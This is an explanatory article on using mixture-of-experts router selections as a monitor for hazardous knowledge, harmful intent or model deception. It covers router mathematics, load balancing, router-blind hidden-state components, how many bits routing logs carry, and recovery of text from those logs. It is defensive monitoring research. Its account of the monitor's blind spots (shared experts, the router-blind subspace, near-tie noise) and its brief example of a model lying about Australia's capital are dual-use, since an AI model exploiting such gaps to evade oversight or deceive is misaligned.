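# Reading expert routing in mixture-of-experts models as a sign of dangerous knowledge

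## How a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens, and what a monitor would look for

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, each layer holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token (a short piece of text) through only a few of them. This design lets a developer build a very large model that needs fairly little compute to run, and most large models with downloadable weights now use it. Whoever operates the model can record which experts the router selects as the model works through a text. Some safety researchers hope to use this record as an alarm. If certain experts are selected when the model handles dangerous biology, methods of cyber attack or a lie, a monitor could watch for those experts.

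### From text to hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state for "culture" differs between a text about bacteria and a text about opera. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts each token's hidden state into probabilities for the token that follows.

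In each layer of a conventional ("dense") model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. Each MoE layer has several such networks, called experts, plus the router. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, traces the idea to work by Jacobs and colleagues in 1991, in which all the experts usually ran and a gate mixed their outputs. Shazeer and colleagues later ran only the few highest-scoring experts for each input, so a model could grow without a matching increase in computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese open model, has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them for each token.

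### One layer, step by step

Write $h$ for the hidden state that enters an MoE layer with $N$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$. The layer then does four things.

1. It scores the experts. The router is a matrix $W$ with one row per expert, and $r = Wh$ gives one number for each, the router logits. (Some models also add a fixed bias for each expert.)
2. It selects the $k$ experts with the highest logits. Call this set $S$.
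3. It turns the selected logits into positive weights that sum to 1, with the softmax function: $g_i = e^{r_i} / \sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}$ for each expert $i$ in $S$.
4. It runs the selected experts and adds up their outputs in those proportions: $y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i E_i(h)$.

The layer adds $y$ to the token's vector and passes the sum to the next layer. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single linear map of this kind as the standard router in modern open-weight MoE models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the same procedure with $k = 4$.

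Here is one token going through a toy layer with four experts, $k = 2$ and hidden states of only three numbers. (Real models rescale the vector before scoring it, which the example leaves out.)

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2&0.1\\1.0&0.5&0.0\\-0.5&0.3&0.6\\0.0&0.4&-0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=Wh=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\2.0\\-0.5\\1.0\end{pmatrix}$$

Experts 2 and 4 have the highest logits, 2.0 and 1.0. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.72$, their weights come to 0.73 and 0.27. Experts 1 and 3 do not run. If expert 2 outputs $(1, 0, 2)$ and expert 4 outputs $(0, 4, -2)$, the layer's output is about $(0.73, 1.08, 0.92)$.

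A log of expert selections for this token would hold only {2, 4}, without showing that expert 2 was selected by a wide margin while expert 4's logit was only slightly higher than expert 1's. If the last number of $h$ changes from −1 to 0, the logits become 0.9, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.8, and the log reads {1, 2}. Someone with only the log would see that expert 1 had replaced expert 4, but not that the logits had shifted only slightly.

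Real layers are much larger than this. Yoon and colleagues list the dimensions of the four open models they study:

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 |

A shared expert runs on every token, whatever the router does. Li explains that it holds what all tokens need, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn it. Because a shared expert is always on, its activity gives a monitor no information, and any hazardous knowledge stored there would not show up in the routing log.

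Newer models also vary the scoring. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running that model, describes how the model's router chooses experts. The router converts each logit into a score between 0 and 1, adds a correction bias specific to each expert, and selects the 16 experts with the highest totals out of 896. It then computes the weights from the scores without the bias. An expert can therefore be selected because of its bias and still contribute little to the output, so a log of selections alone would overstate that expert's role.

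### Load balancing, and what the router learns

That correction bias is one of several methods of load balancing, which means spreading tokens evenly over the experts. Without load balancing, popular experts would improve and attract still more tokens, while experts that received none would learn nothing. Balancing also prevents hardware delays, because a large model's experts sit on different chips and one overloaded chip holds up the rest.

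A common form of load balancing adds a penalty during training. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, use a simplified version. For $M$ tokens with hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_M$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \left\| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \right\|^2 .$$

The penalty depends only on each expert's average share, not on which tokens make up that share. It is zero when every expert has the same average share.

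Some arithmetic shows why this matters for rare subjects. Under perfect balance each expert in gpt-oss-20b handles 4/32 of all tokens, or 12.5%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one token in 100,000 concerns hazardous virology and that a single expert in some layer handles every one of them. Out of a million tokens that expert processes 125,000, of which 10 are the hazardous ones. More than 99.99% of its work would be something else, so a monitor could hardly treat each use of it as an alarm. It would have to look for combinations of experts or for unusual frequencies. (Whether experts line up with subjects at all is a separate, empirical matter.)

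The router may not select the best experts for a token, because training measures only the error of the route the model actually took. Yoon and colleagues went through correct solutions to hard mathematics problems token by token in the last MoE layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, comparing the router's eight experts with 32 sampled alternative sets of eight. They scored each set by the probability the model then gave to the actual next token. Where the alternatives gave that token an average probability above 0.9, the router's set ranked first 51.9% of the time. Where they gave it an average of 0.5 or less, which was 6.9% of tokens, the router's set ranked first only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 3% for a random pick among the 33 sets. The best of 32 samples owes some of its advantage to chance, and results from mathematics may not carry over to virology. Still, the result is a reason not to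 assume that an expert holds the knowledge the model needs for a token just because the router selected it.

### Reading the record

The router runs during both prefill, when the model processes the whole prompt before generating any output, and generation, when it produces the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in. A monitor that reads routing during prefill can block an answer before it starts, but it has only the prompt to analyze. During generation it can also follow the answer, but it reacts later. The routing records from the two phases are not interchangeable. Wang and colleagues found prompts with different meanings that activated nearly the same experts during prefill and different ones once generation began.

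To judge a text from its routing record, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal signals. They collect texts with known labels, run the model on them, and store the signals. For routing, these might be the share of a text's tokens that went to each expert. They then fit a weight for each signal and test the probe on texts held back from the fitting. The probe gives each text a score, and researchers usually measure its quality by AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two hazardous texts the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless texts 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a hazardous text with a harmless one, and the hazardous text scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and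 a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't reflect how rare hazardous texts are in real traffic, so a probe can have a good AUROC even if the large majority of the texts it flags are harmless.

A probe can read hidden states just as well, but one reason to use routing is that it takes less storage. For each token, gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each of its 24 layers. That makes 96 selections of five bits each, or 60 bytes. Its hidden states have 2,880 numbers per layer, or 69,120 per token, which take about 138 kilobytes at two bytes each. A conversation of a thousand tokens therefore needs 60 kilobytes for routing and 138 megabytes for hidden states. The difference may be smaller in practice, since a hidden-state probe may need only one layer (5.8 kilobytes a token), and an operator who runs the probe while the model is running need not store the hidden states at all.

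The model also has to make these selections in order to run, so they already exist. They are discrete, so an auditor can count how often layer 9 used expert 17 and compare two texts directly, without interpreting a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The title of *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) suggests that they carry a good deal of information.

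A monitor based on routing would apply widely. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model released at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 is an MoE, though "most" is probably safer than "every". Any operator or outside researcher can log the router in an open-weight model, whereas only the provider can do so in a closed one.

### Four things a monitor might be asked to detect

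"Dangerous" covers at least four different properties, and a detector for one may be useless for another. Four cases illustrate the differences. In the first, someone asks how a vaccine prepares the immune system for a virus. In the second, someone asks an expert-level question about laboratory methods for altering a dangerous virus. In the third, someone requests a message that will terrify a former partner. In the fourth, a model that answers "Canberra" when asked plainly for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" when instructed to mislead.

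| Case | Subject is virology | Hazardous knowledge | Harmful intent | Deception by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine question | yes | no | no sign of it | no |
| Question on altering a dangerous virus | yes | yes | impossible to tell | no |
| Threatening message | no | no | yes | no |
| "Sydney" | no | no | not necessarily | yes |

The subject of a text is the easiest thing to detect because nearly every sentence reflects it. Hazardous knowledge is narrower and comes in degrees, so an expert has to decide where ordinary virology ends. A probe trained to separate hazardous virology questions from everyday chat can reach a high AUROC by recognising virology, and it would then flag the vaccine question too. Testing the probe on harmless texts about closely related topics would expose this problem. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how to make such texts.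 Its workflow extracts 25 topics each from a set of hazardous biology questions and a set of hazardous cyber questions, then generates 100 harmless questions per field on those topics. The harmless biology questions focus on areas such as mechanisms of action, evolutionary history and diagnostic principles, while the cyber questions deliberately imitate the technical depth and attacker's perspective of the originals.

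Intent is different because it belongs to the person asking. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker type the same question after the same preceding conversation, the model computes the same hidden states for both (apart from tiny numerical noise) and so routes the tokens the same way. No probe on any internal signal can tell those two users apart. A monitor can only hope to find intent that shows in the text, as in the threatening message, and even that signal may be faint. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, Siddiky (2026) found only modest separation between the two kinds of prompt.

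Deception presents the opposite problem, because the answer alone doesn't show whether a model is lying. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital may be lying, or it may be too weak to have learned the right answer. The difference lies in what the model has represented internally, which is a reason to look at internal signals. It also makes labeling difficult, because whoever builds the training set can't just collect false answers and must first show that the model represents the correct answer internally.

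### WMDP, the usual stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Research on hazardous knowledge needs examples that researchers can publish without teaching anyone to build a weapon. The most common source is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions released with *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

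WMDP measures dangerous knowledge by proxy. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The lowest is textbook material, such as the function of mitochondria, and the highest is instructions for a weapon. WMDP's questions cover the middle level, which consists of precursors, neighbours or components of the highest. In biology, these include viral reverse genetics (methods for reconstructing viruses) and research on making pathogens more transmissible. In cybersecurity, 1,242 of the 1,987 questions are about finding vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks.

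Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, which left them with a private test of more dangerous material. The open model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, and its scores on the two sets also moved together after "unlearning", a form of training meant to erase the hazardous knowledge. These results are decent support for using the public questions as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge, though they come from one small set of questions and a few comparisons of overall accuracy.

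According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Open MoE models do score high, so they have knowledge that a monitor could look for. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b at 86.3% in biology and 73.3% in chemistry, where guessing would give 25%.

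WMDP does not measure intent. Its items are exam questions with no user or purpose attached, and Li and colleagues leave purpose to checks on who the customer is and what they want the model for. Consistent with this, gpt-oss-120b refused only 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions in the same tests, which suggests that they do not much resemble the requests it has learned to refuse. The benchmark also does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in an interactive setting, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes alongside its own chemistry results.

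The format creates two further problems for studying routing with these questions. In the usual protocol, which the Beam report describes, each input consists of a task description, the question, four options labelled A to D and the cue "Answer:". If the harmless texts in an experiment lack that layout, a probe can separate them from the questions by layout alone. The protocol also scores a model by comparing the likelihoods of the four labels, so the model never writes an answer. The routing record therefore covers only prefill and doesn't show how a model routes tokens while explaining something hazardous.

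## What the router can see and how much its choices reveal

A routing monitor can work only if whatever makes a text hazardous also affects which experts the router selects. The router's only input is the current token's hidden state, so any information about the rest of the text must reach it through that state.

It follows that routing cannot contain information about a text that the hidden states lack. An ideal detector that used hidden states would do at least as well as an ideal detector that used routing. (Real detectors learn from limited data, and a smaller signal can be easier to learn from, so the order may differ in practice.)

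In a privacy experiment, *When Routing Reveals Membership* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned OLMoE-1B-7B on a set of scientific papers, then tested whether the router's view of the hidden states could be used to identify which papers had been in the set. The AUROC was close to 0.5 (chance) before fine-tuning and 0.661 after two passes over the papers. It was also 0.661 when the experiment was repeated with the router's weights frozen. The frozen router had learned nothing about the papers, so the information must have come from the hidden states that fine-tuning had changed.

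### Similar hidden states give similar logits

Wang and colleagues turn this dependence into an inequality, Proposition 1 of *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. Take two tokens with hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$, and let $d = h_i - h_j$ be the difference between them. Because the router is linear, the difference between their logits is $Wd$. Now pick the $r$ directions that account for most of the size of the hidden states in some dataset, and let $\Pi$ be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector lying along those directions. Then

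$$\|Wh_i - Wh_j\| \;\le\; \|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi d\| \;+\; \|W(I-\Pi)d\| .$$

The bars around a vector mean its length, and the bars around a matrix mean the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the proof, we split $d$ into $\Pi d$ and the remainder $(I-\Pi)d$, multiply both by $W$, and use the fact that the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. We then bound the length of $W\Pi d$ by the stretching factor of $W$ times the length of $\Pi d$.

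The inequality says that the logits of two tokens can differ by at most a constant times the difference between their hidden states along the main directions, plus a remainder that is usually small. If the hidden states are nearly equal, the logits must be too. But hidden states that are far apart may, as far as the inequality goes, have very different logits or identical ones.

A toy router with two experts and hidden states of three numbers is enough to see this. Suppose it selects one expert per token:

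$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

| Token | Hidden state | Logits | Expert selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2, 5) | (3, −1) | 1 |
| B | (1.1, 1.9, 5) | (3, −0.8) | 1 |
| C | (1, 2, −5) | (3, −1) | 1 |
| D | (4, 2, 5) | (6, 2) | 1 |
| E | (1, 0.1, 5) | (1.1, 0.9) | 1 |
| F | (1, −0.1, 5) | (0.9, 1.1) | 2 |

This matrix stretches vectors by at most $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Tokens A and B are 0.14 apart, so their logits can be at most 0.2 apart, and that is the actual distance between them. Tokens A and C are 10 apart but have the same logits, because both rows of $W$ have a zero in the third place. If harmless and hazardous virology differed only in the third number, this router would send both to the same expert.

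Tokens E and F are both close to a tie between experts, like the one in the earlier toy layer, so a small change switches the expert. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) derives how much the logits can change without changing the selection. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest unselected one. The selection stays the same if every logit moves by less than $\gamma/2$. For token A the gap is 4, so each logit can move by less than 2. For token E the gap is 0.2, so the limit is 0.1, and the step to F moves each logit by twice that.

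Wang and colleagues checked the inequality on the middle layers of five trained models, using 16 sequences of web text. They plotted the distance between hidden states against the distance between logits for every pair of tokens. The points form a triangle because tokens with close hidden states also have close logits, while tokens with distant hidden states have logits that range from similar to very different. They found the same pattern in some of the models when they compared whole texts, using 100 sequences of web text and 100 of mathematics. Their abstract calls hidden-state similarity "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but their proposition and plots support only "sufficient".

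Even the word "sufficient" needs care when the record shows only which experts were selected. In a further test on 50,000 tokens of mathematical text, Wang and colleagues removed the smaller directions from the hidden states, keeping 1,200 of 2,048, and checked how the ranking of experts changed. The top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the expert in sixth place changed for more than 40% of tokens. In a model that selects eight experts per token, the last few places therefore seem to depend on small details of the hidden state, so a log that counts all eight equally will include a good deal of noise.

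### The part of the hidden state that the router ignores

The third number in the toy example belongs to a part of the hidden state that has no effect on routing. Every linear router with fewer experts than hidden-state dimensions has such a part, and Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, show how to calculate it. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, gives a set of perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of $W$. With those vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$,

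$$h^{\text{vis}} = VV^{\top}h, \qquad h^{\text{blind}} = h - h^{\text{vis}}, \qquad Wh^{\text{blind}} = 0 .$$

The logits depend only on the router-visible part $h^{\text{vis}}$. The router-blind part $h^{\text{blind}}$ is perpendicular to it. For token A, $h^{\text{vis}} = (1, 2, 0)$ and $h^{\text{blind}} = (0, 0, 5)$. The router's weights determine the split, so it needs no training or fitting.

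Labzin and colleagues narrow the visible part a little further by subtracting the average row from $W$ before doing the decomposition, because only differences between logits affect the router's choices. For example, token D in the table differs from token A by 3 in its first number, which raises both logits by 3 and changes neither the selection nor the weights. After the subtraction, the rows span at most $N-1$ directions for $N$ experts. In the toy router, the only direction left is the second number. In four trained models, keeping only these directions left every selection unchanged.

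By that count, the router in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to at most 127 of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions, about 6%, and the router in gpt-oss-20b responds to at most 31 of 2,880, about 1%. But the selected experts process the whole hidden state, so a hazardous detail in the part the router doesn't respond to could affect the model's answer without affecting that layer's routing.

It could still affect routing one layer later. Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part separately, in six models with 7 to 106 billion parameters, using about 2 million tokens of text. The probes had to predict the top-ranked expert at the current layer or at the next one:

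| Probe input | Current layer's expert | Next layer's expert |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Router-blind part | about 67% | about 65 to 75% |

The 99% is close to guaranteed, since the visible part fixes the logits and the probe only has to relearn the router. The probe can reach 67% from the blind part, which cannot influence the current choice, because both parts of a hidden state come from the same token in the same context, so one is a good clue to the other. The last column is more informative because it shows that the blind part at one layer does much to determine the choice at the next. Ye and colleagues conclude that each layer turns some of the unread content into the signal for the next router.

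They also say that the visible part has almost no information about the next layer's expert, which is too strong. A random guess among equally used experts would be right 1% to 3% of the time in these models, so 35% is far above chance. The two parts also differ in size. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the blind part has 1,920 dimensions and the visible part has only 128, which gives the blind part an advantage in any comparison of how well they predict. Labzin and colleagues addressed this by comparing the router's directions with an equally large set chosen to cover the most variation in the hidden states. In four models, a decoder recovered 99% or more of the selected experts from the router's directions, but only 41% to 80% from the other set. However, the most variable directions were much easier to predict from one layer to the next. So the router seems to depend on a particular slice of the hidden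 state, and that slice changes more between layers than the rest does.

A monitor that records one layer could therefore miss a distinction that would show up in the layer above. Recording many layers helps, but a faint distinction may still not reach any router. Ye and colleagues found that router weights are largest on the dimensions of the hidden state that have the largest values. A probe using only the top 2% of dimensions by size, about 40 numbers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, could predict the top-ranked expert 31% to 78% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1% to 6% for the same number of dimensions chosen at random. It is unknown whether the difference between permitted and hazardous virology is among those large values, and there is no obvious reason to expect that of a subtle difference in a rare subject.

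A small part of the hidden state can still carry a lot of information. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) trained probes to identify which kind of reasoning step a model was writing. The probes scored 0.608 using the 128 router logits of one layer and 0.658 using the full hidden state. A perfect score is 1, and always guessing the most common kind scores 0.096.

### How many bits a selection can hold

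Most routing logs keep the selected experts and drop the logits. There is a simple upper limit on what such a log can contain. If a router picks $k$ experts out of $n$ and the order does not matter, the number of possible selections is $\binom{n}{k}$, and one selection can carry at most

$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k} \text{ bits.}$$

With $b$ bits, one can tell $2^b$ cases apart. Mixtral 8x7B, an older model, picks 2 of 8 experts in each layer. There are 28 possible pairs, so its choices can carry up to about 4.8 bits per layer, or 154 bits over 32 layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 of 128, which allows about 1.43 trillion selections and up to 40.4 bits per layer, or about 1,940 bits over 48 layers.

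| Model | Selection | Most bits per layer | Layers | Most bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 4.8 | 32 | 154 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 15.1 | 24 | 363 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 32.0 | 16 | 513 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 40.4 | 48 | 1,938 |

A result found in Mixtral may therefore say little about newer models, whose routing records have room for several times as much.

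A model would reach these limits only if it used every combination of experts equally often and each layer's selection were independent of the others, and neither is true. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, by Nuriyev and Kulp, uses observed frequencies to estimate how much information each layer's selection carries in gpt-oss-20b. The estimates for the 24 layers add up to about 206 bits per token, compared with the limit of 363. Even 206 is too high, because the sum counts information shared between layers more than once, and the first seven layers overlap heavily.

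The joint information across all layers is hard to measure because there are so many possible combinations of experts. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 22.2 bits for a model with 24 layers and 16 experts, counting only each token's top-ranked expert at each layer. The maximum is 4 bits per layer, or 96 bits in all. But the sample had about 7 million tokens, so the measurement would have been only about 22.7 bits even if every token had taken a different route. The true figure could be far higher than 22.2, and the sample is too small to show whether tokens keep to a tiny share of the possible routes.

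Discarding the logits also discards the margins, but for some purposes this matters little. Tan and colleagues added routing data to an attack that guesses from a model's outputs whether a document was in its fine-tuning set. Across three models and three kinds of text, they measured the share of training documents the attack caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Averaged routing probabilities raised that share by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points, and plain counts of selected experts raised it by 2.8 to 10.4 points. Averaging over a whole document probably smooths out many of the near-ties that make single selections unreliable.

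### Recovering the text from the experts

The vocabulary of gpt-oss-20b has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one takes at most 17.6 bits. A token's routing record may hold up to 206 bits, enough to identify the token and carry much other information. Nuriyev and Kulp tested whether the record does identify the token.

They ran gpt-oss-20b over 100 million tokens of web text, split into 32-token pieces, and recorded which four experts each of the 24 layers selected for every token. They did not record the logits or the order of the four experts. They then trained networks to reconstruct the text from these selections. A small network that handled each token separately identified the right token 63.1% of the time on new text. A larger one that used all 32 tokens' records together was right 91.2% of the time, and the correct token was among its ten best guesses 94.8% of the time.

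Some of the improvement from 63.1% to 91.2% must come from the regularity of language. A decoder that has identified "the cat sat on the" needs little help from routing to guess the next word. An average over all tokens gives the most weight to common words, so the same accuracy may not hold for the name of a rare pathogen. Nuriyev and Kulp did not test how well the method works on much longer texts, or whether a decoder trained on one model works on another. Replacing some of the selections with random experts lowered the accuracy, but not to zero.

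Even so, a monitor that stored expert selections instead of conversations would do little to protect users' privacy, because someone with a copy of the model could reconstruct much of what users wrote from the selections. Nuriyev and Kulp advise operators to handle routing logs as carefully as the text itself.

### Why middle layers seem to ignore the words

This recovery is hard to reconcile with another finding by Ye and colleagues. They tested where the hidden state keeps three surface features: the token's identity, its position in the text, and the text's language. In all six models, these features were mostly in the router-blind part. The gap was widest in the middle layers, where they were nearly absent from the part that drives routing. One of the six was gpt-oss-20b, the same model from which Nuriyev and Kulp recovered the text. If its routing largely doesn't depend on the token's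 identity, the expert selections should not reveal the token.

The simplest explanation is that the recovery used all 24 layers. Ye and colleagues found that surface features return to the part the router can see at the earliest and final layers, and a single layer of gpt-oss-20b can carry up to 15.1 of the 17.6 bits needed to identify a token. A few early layers could supply most of the information the decoder needed.

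Measurements by Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, fit this account. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts, write 851 versions of a sorting program from one prompt, and compared the experts selected at matching positions. Their measure of overlap is the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts in the two sets. For programs that compiled to different machine code, it came out as follows:

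| Layer | Same token | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| 14 | 0.485 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.437 | 0.194 |
| 38 | 0.401 | 0.118 |

Two random selections would overlap by about 0.016. An overlap of 0.709 corresponds to between six and seven shared experts out of eight, and 0.437 to about five. Token identity therefore matters most at the first layer and less in the middle layers, where the shared context matters more. Token identity still matters throughout, and even at layer 20 the overlap is more than twice as large for the same token as for different tokens. All the programs came from a single prompt, so their contexts were unusually alike, and two uses of a word in unrelated texts would probably share fewer experts.

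Small amounts of information about a token's identity can also add up across layers. If each of a dozen middle layers provided one independent bit about the token, together they would narrow 201,088 candidates down to about 50. The middle layers respond to the token's role in its context, which also helps identify it. If one layer's routing indicates that a word is a verb of speaking and another's indicates that it begins with a capital letter, few candidates remain. Ye and colleagues' test of token identity covered only the 100 most common tokens, which leaves some doubt about the rest of the vocabulary. Nuriyev and Kulp did not train a decoder on the middle layers alone, which would directly test how well those layers identify tokens.

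*Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that routing depends on context. It compares the experts selected when a model is about to produce the token that marks the end of its answer. The selections fell into groups according to which of ten mathematics problems the model had been solving, and less than 5% of nearest neighbours belonged to the wrong problem. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the input token could vary from one answer to the next, and that may account for some of the grouping. Wang and colleagues did keep the input token the same, placing the word "apple" in an everyday text and in one about programming. In gpt-oss-20b, the selected experts were largely the same at the first layer and increasingly different at later layers, though this is a single example.

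### Information that no single expert reveals

A decoder that recovers 91.2% of the tokens could pass its output to an ordinary text classifier, so routing can reveal hazardous biology indirectly. This doesn't help an operator who already has the text. A routing monitor is appealing because it might be more direct, with a few experts whose use signals the hazard, or because it might detect something the text doesn't show, such as a lie. Text recovery is no evidence for either. The decoder is a network trained on 100 million tokens of known text, and it can translate the expert selections without any expert specializing in viruses or deception.

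A router's choices can identify every hazardous text in combination even when no single expert is informative. Suppose two layers have two experts each. Hazardous texts go through expert 1 in both layers or expert 2 in both, equally often. Harmless texts go through expert 1 and then 2, or 2 and then 1, also equally often. Anyone who knows both choices can tell the two kinds of text apart. But each expert handles half of the hazardous texts and half of the harmless ones, so counting how often any one of them runs gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a weighted sum of the counts does no better.

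Real experts are less extreme than that, but they do mix subjects. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (*RouterInterp*, 2026) predicted expert selections in gpt-oss-20b fairly well (scoring 0.73, where 1 is perfect) from sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in the hidden state that tend to match one recognizable concept. They sorted the 20 most predictive features for each expert by meaning and found about 11 groups on average. An expert devoted to one subject would have had one group, and a random assortment of features about 17. Someone who sees in a log that such an expert was selected still has to work out which of its 11 or so subjects led to the selection.

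## Checking whether experts prefer particular subjects

An expert that responds to 11 groups of features may still run far more often on biology than on law. To check, researchers give a model texts from several subjects, record which experts the router selects, and compare how often each expert is selected on each subject with the rate expected by chance.

### Counting selections by subject

The usual measure comes from Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, which introduced the open model of that name. They define the domain specialization of expert $E_i$ for a subject $D$ as

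$$\frac{N_{E_i,D}}{N_D},$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from that subject and $N_{E_i,D}$ is the number of those for which the router selected $E_i$. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so an expert that ran equally often on everything would score 8/64 = 12.5%. In Mixtral the chance level is 2/8 = 25%. Every token in OLMoE uses exactly eight experts per layer, so a layer's 64 scores for a subject always average 12.5%. If one expert scores higher, others must score lower.

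Suppose the router selects expert 17 for 2,500 out of 10,000 biology tokens. Its score is 25%, twice the 12.5% expected by chance. How strong this evidence is depends on how many documents the tokens came from, because tokens in the same document tend to resemble each other. If 10,000 tokens from a few papers carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard error around 12.5% is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875/100}$, or 3.3 percentage points. OLMoE has 1,024 experts across its 16 layers, and about 23 of them would then score more than two standard errors above chance by luck. It is therefore safer to choose the experts using one half of the documents and measure their preference on the other half.

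Chance is also a lenient baseline. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compared a learned router with a frozen one in a model that routed whole texts at a time, and found similar, weak topic patterns with both. Some preference for subjects can appear even when the router has learned nothing, because texts on one subject have similar hidden states. A stricter check would multiply the model's stored hidden states by a random matrix of the router's shape and count which experts that matrix would have selected.

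### Why a preference does not identify the subject

Suppose an expert takes 50% of biology tokens and 12.5% of all others, and biology makes up 1% of traffic. The share of the expert's tokens that are biology is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.125} = \frac{0.005}{0.12875} \approx 3.9\%.$$

The expert scores four times chance for biology, but more than 96% of the tokens it processes are about something else. Even if the router sent it every biology token, biology would make up only 7.5% of its tokens.

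Lasy and colleagues measure in the other direction, dividing the share of an expert's tokens that come from a subject by that subject's share of the whole text. For the expert above, this gives 3.9%/1% = 3.9. Dividing the expert's domain specialization by its overall rate of use gives the same number (50%/12.875%), so either measure can be calculated from the other if the overall rate is known. This expert can seem strongly specialized or hardly specialized at all, depending on whether a paper reports the ratio of 3.9 or the share of 3.9%.

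A monitor can do better by reading a whole document. In a 1,000-token biology text, this expert would run about 500 times, compared with an average of about 125 times in texts on other subjects, which is an easy difference to see. But that average can hide large differences between subjects. The expert might process 45% of chemistry tokens and very few tokens from sports reports, in which case the monitor would confuse chemistry with biology. Anyone who wants to use such an expert needs to know its rates on neighbouring subjects at least as much as its rate on biology.

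### Mixtral, OpenMoE and OLMoE

The first well-known test found almost no sign that experts prefer particular subjects. In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) ran Mixtral 8x7B on parts of the Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, and counted how often each expert was selected in the first, middle and last layers. Physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts from PubMed and philosophy papers all produced very similar distributions. Only a set of synthetic mathematics problems differed, and only marginally. The clearer patterns were in the form of the text, such as indentation in computer code, which always went to the same experts.

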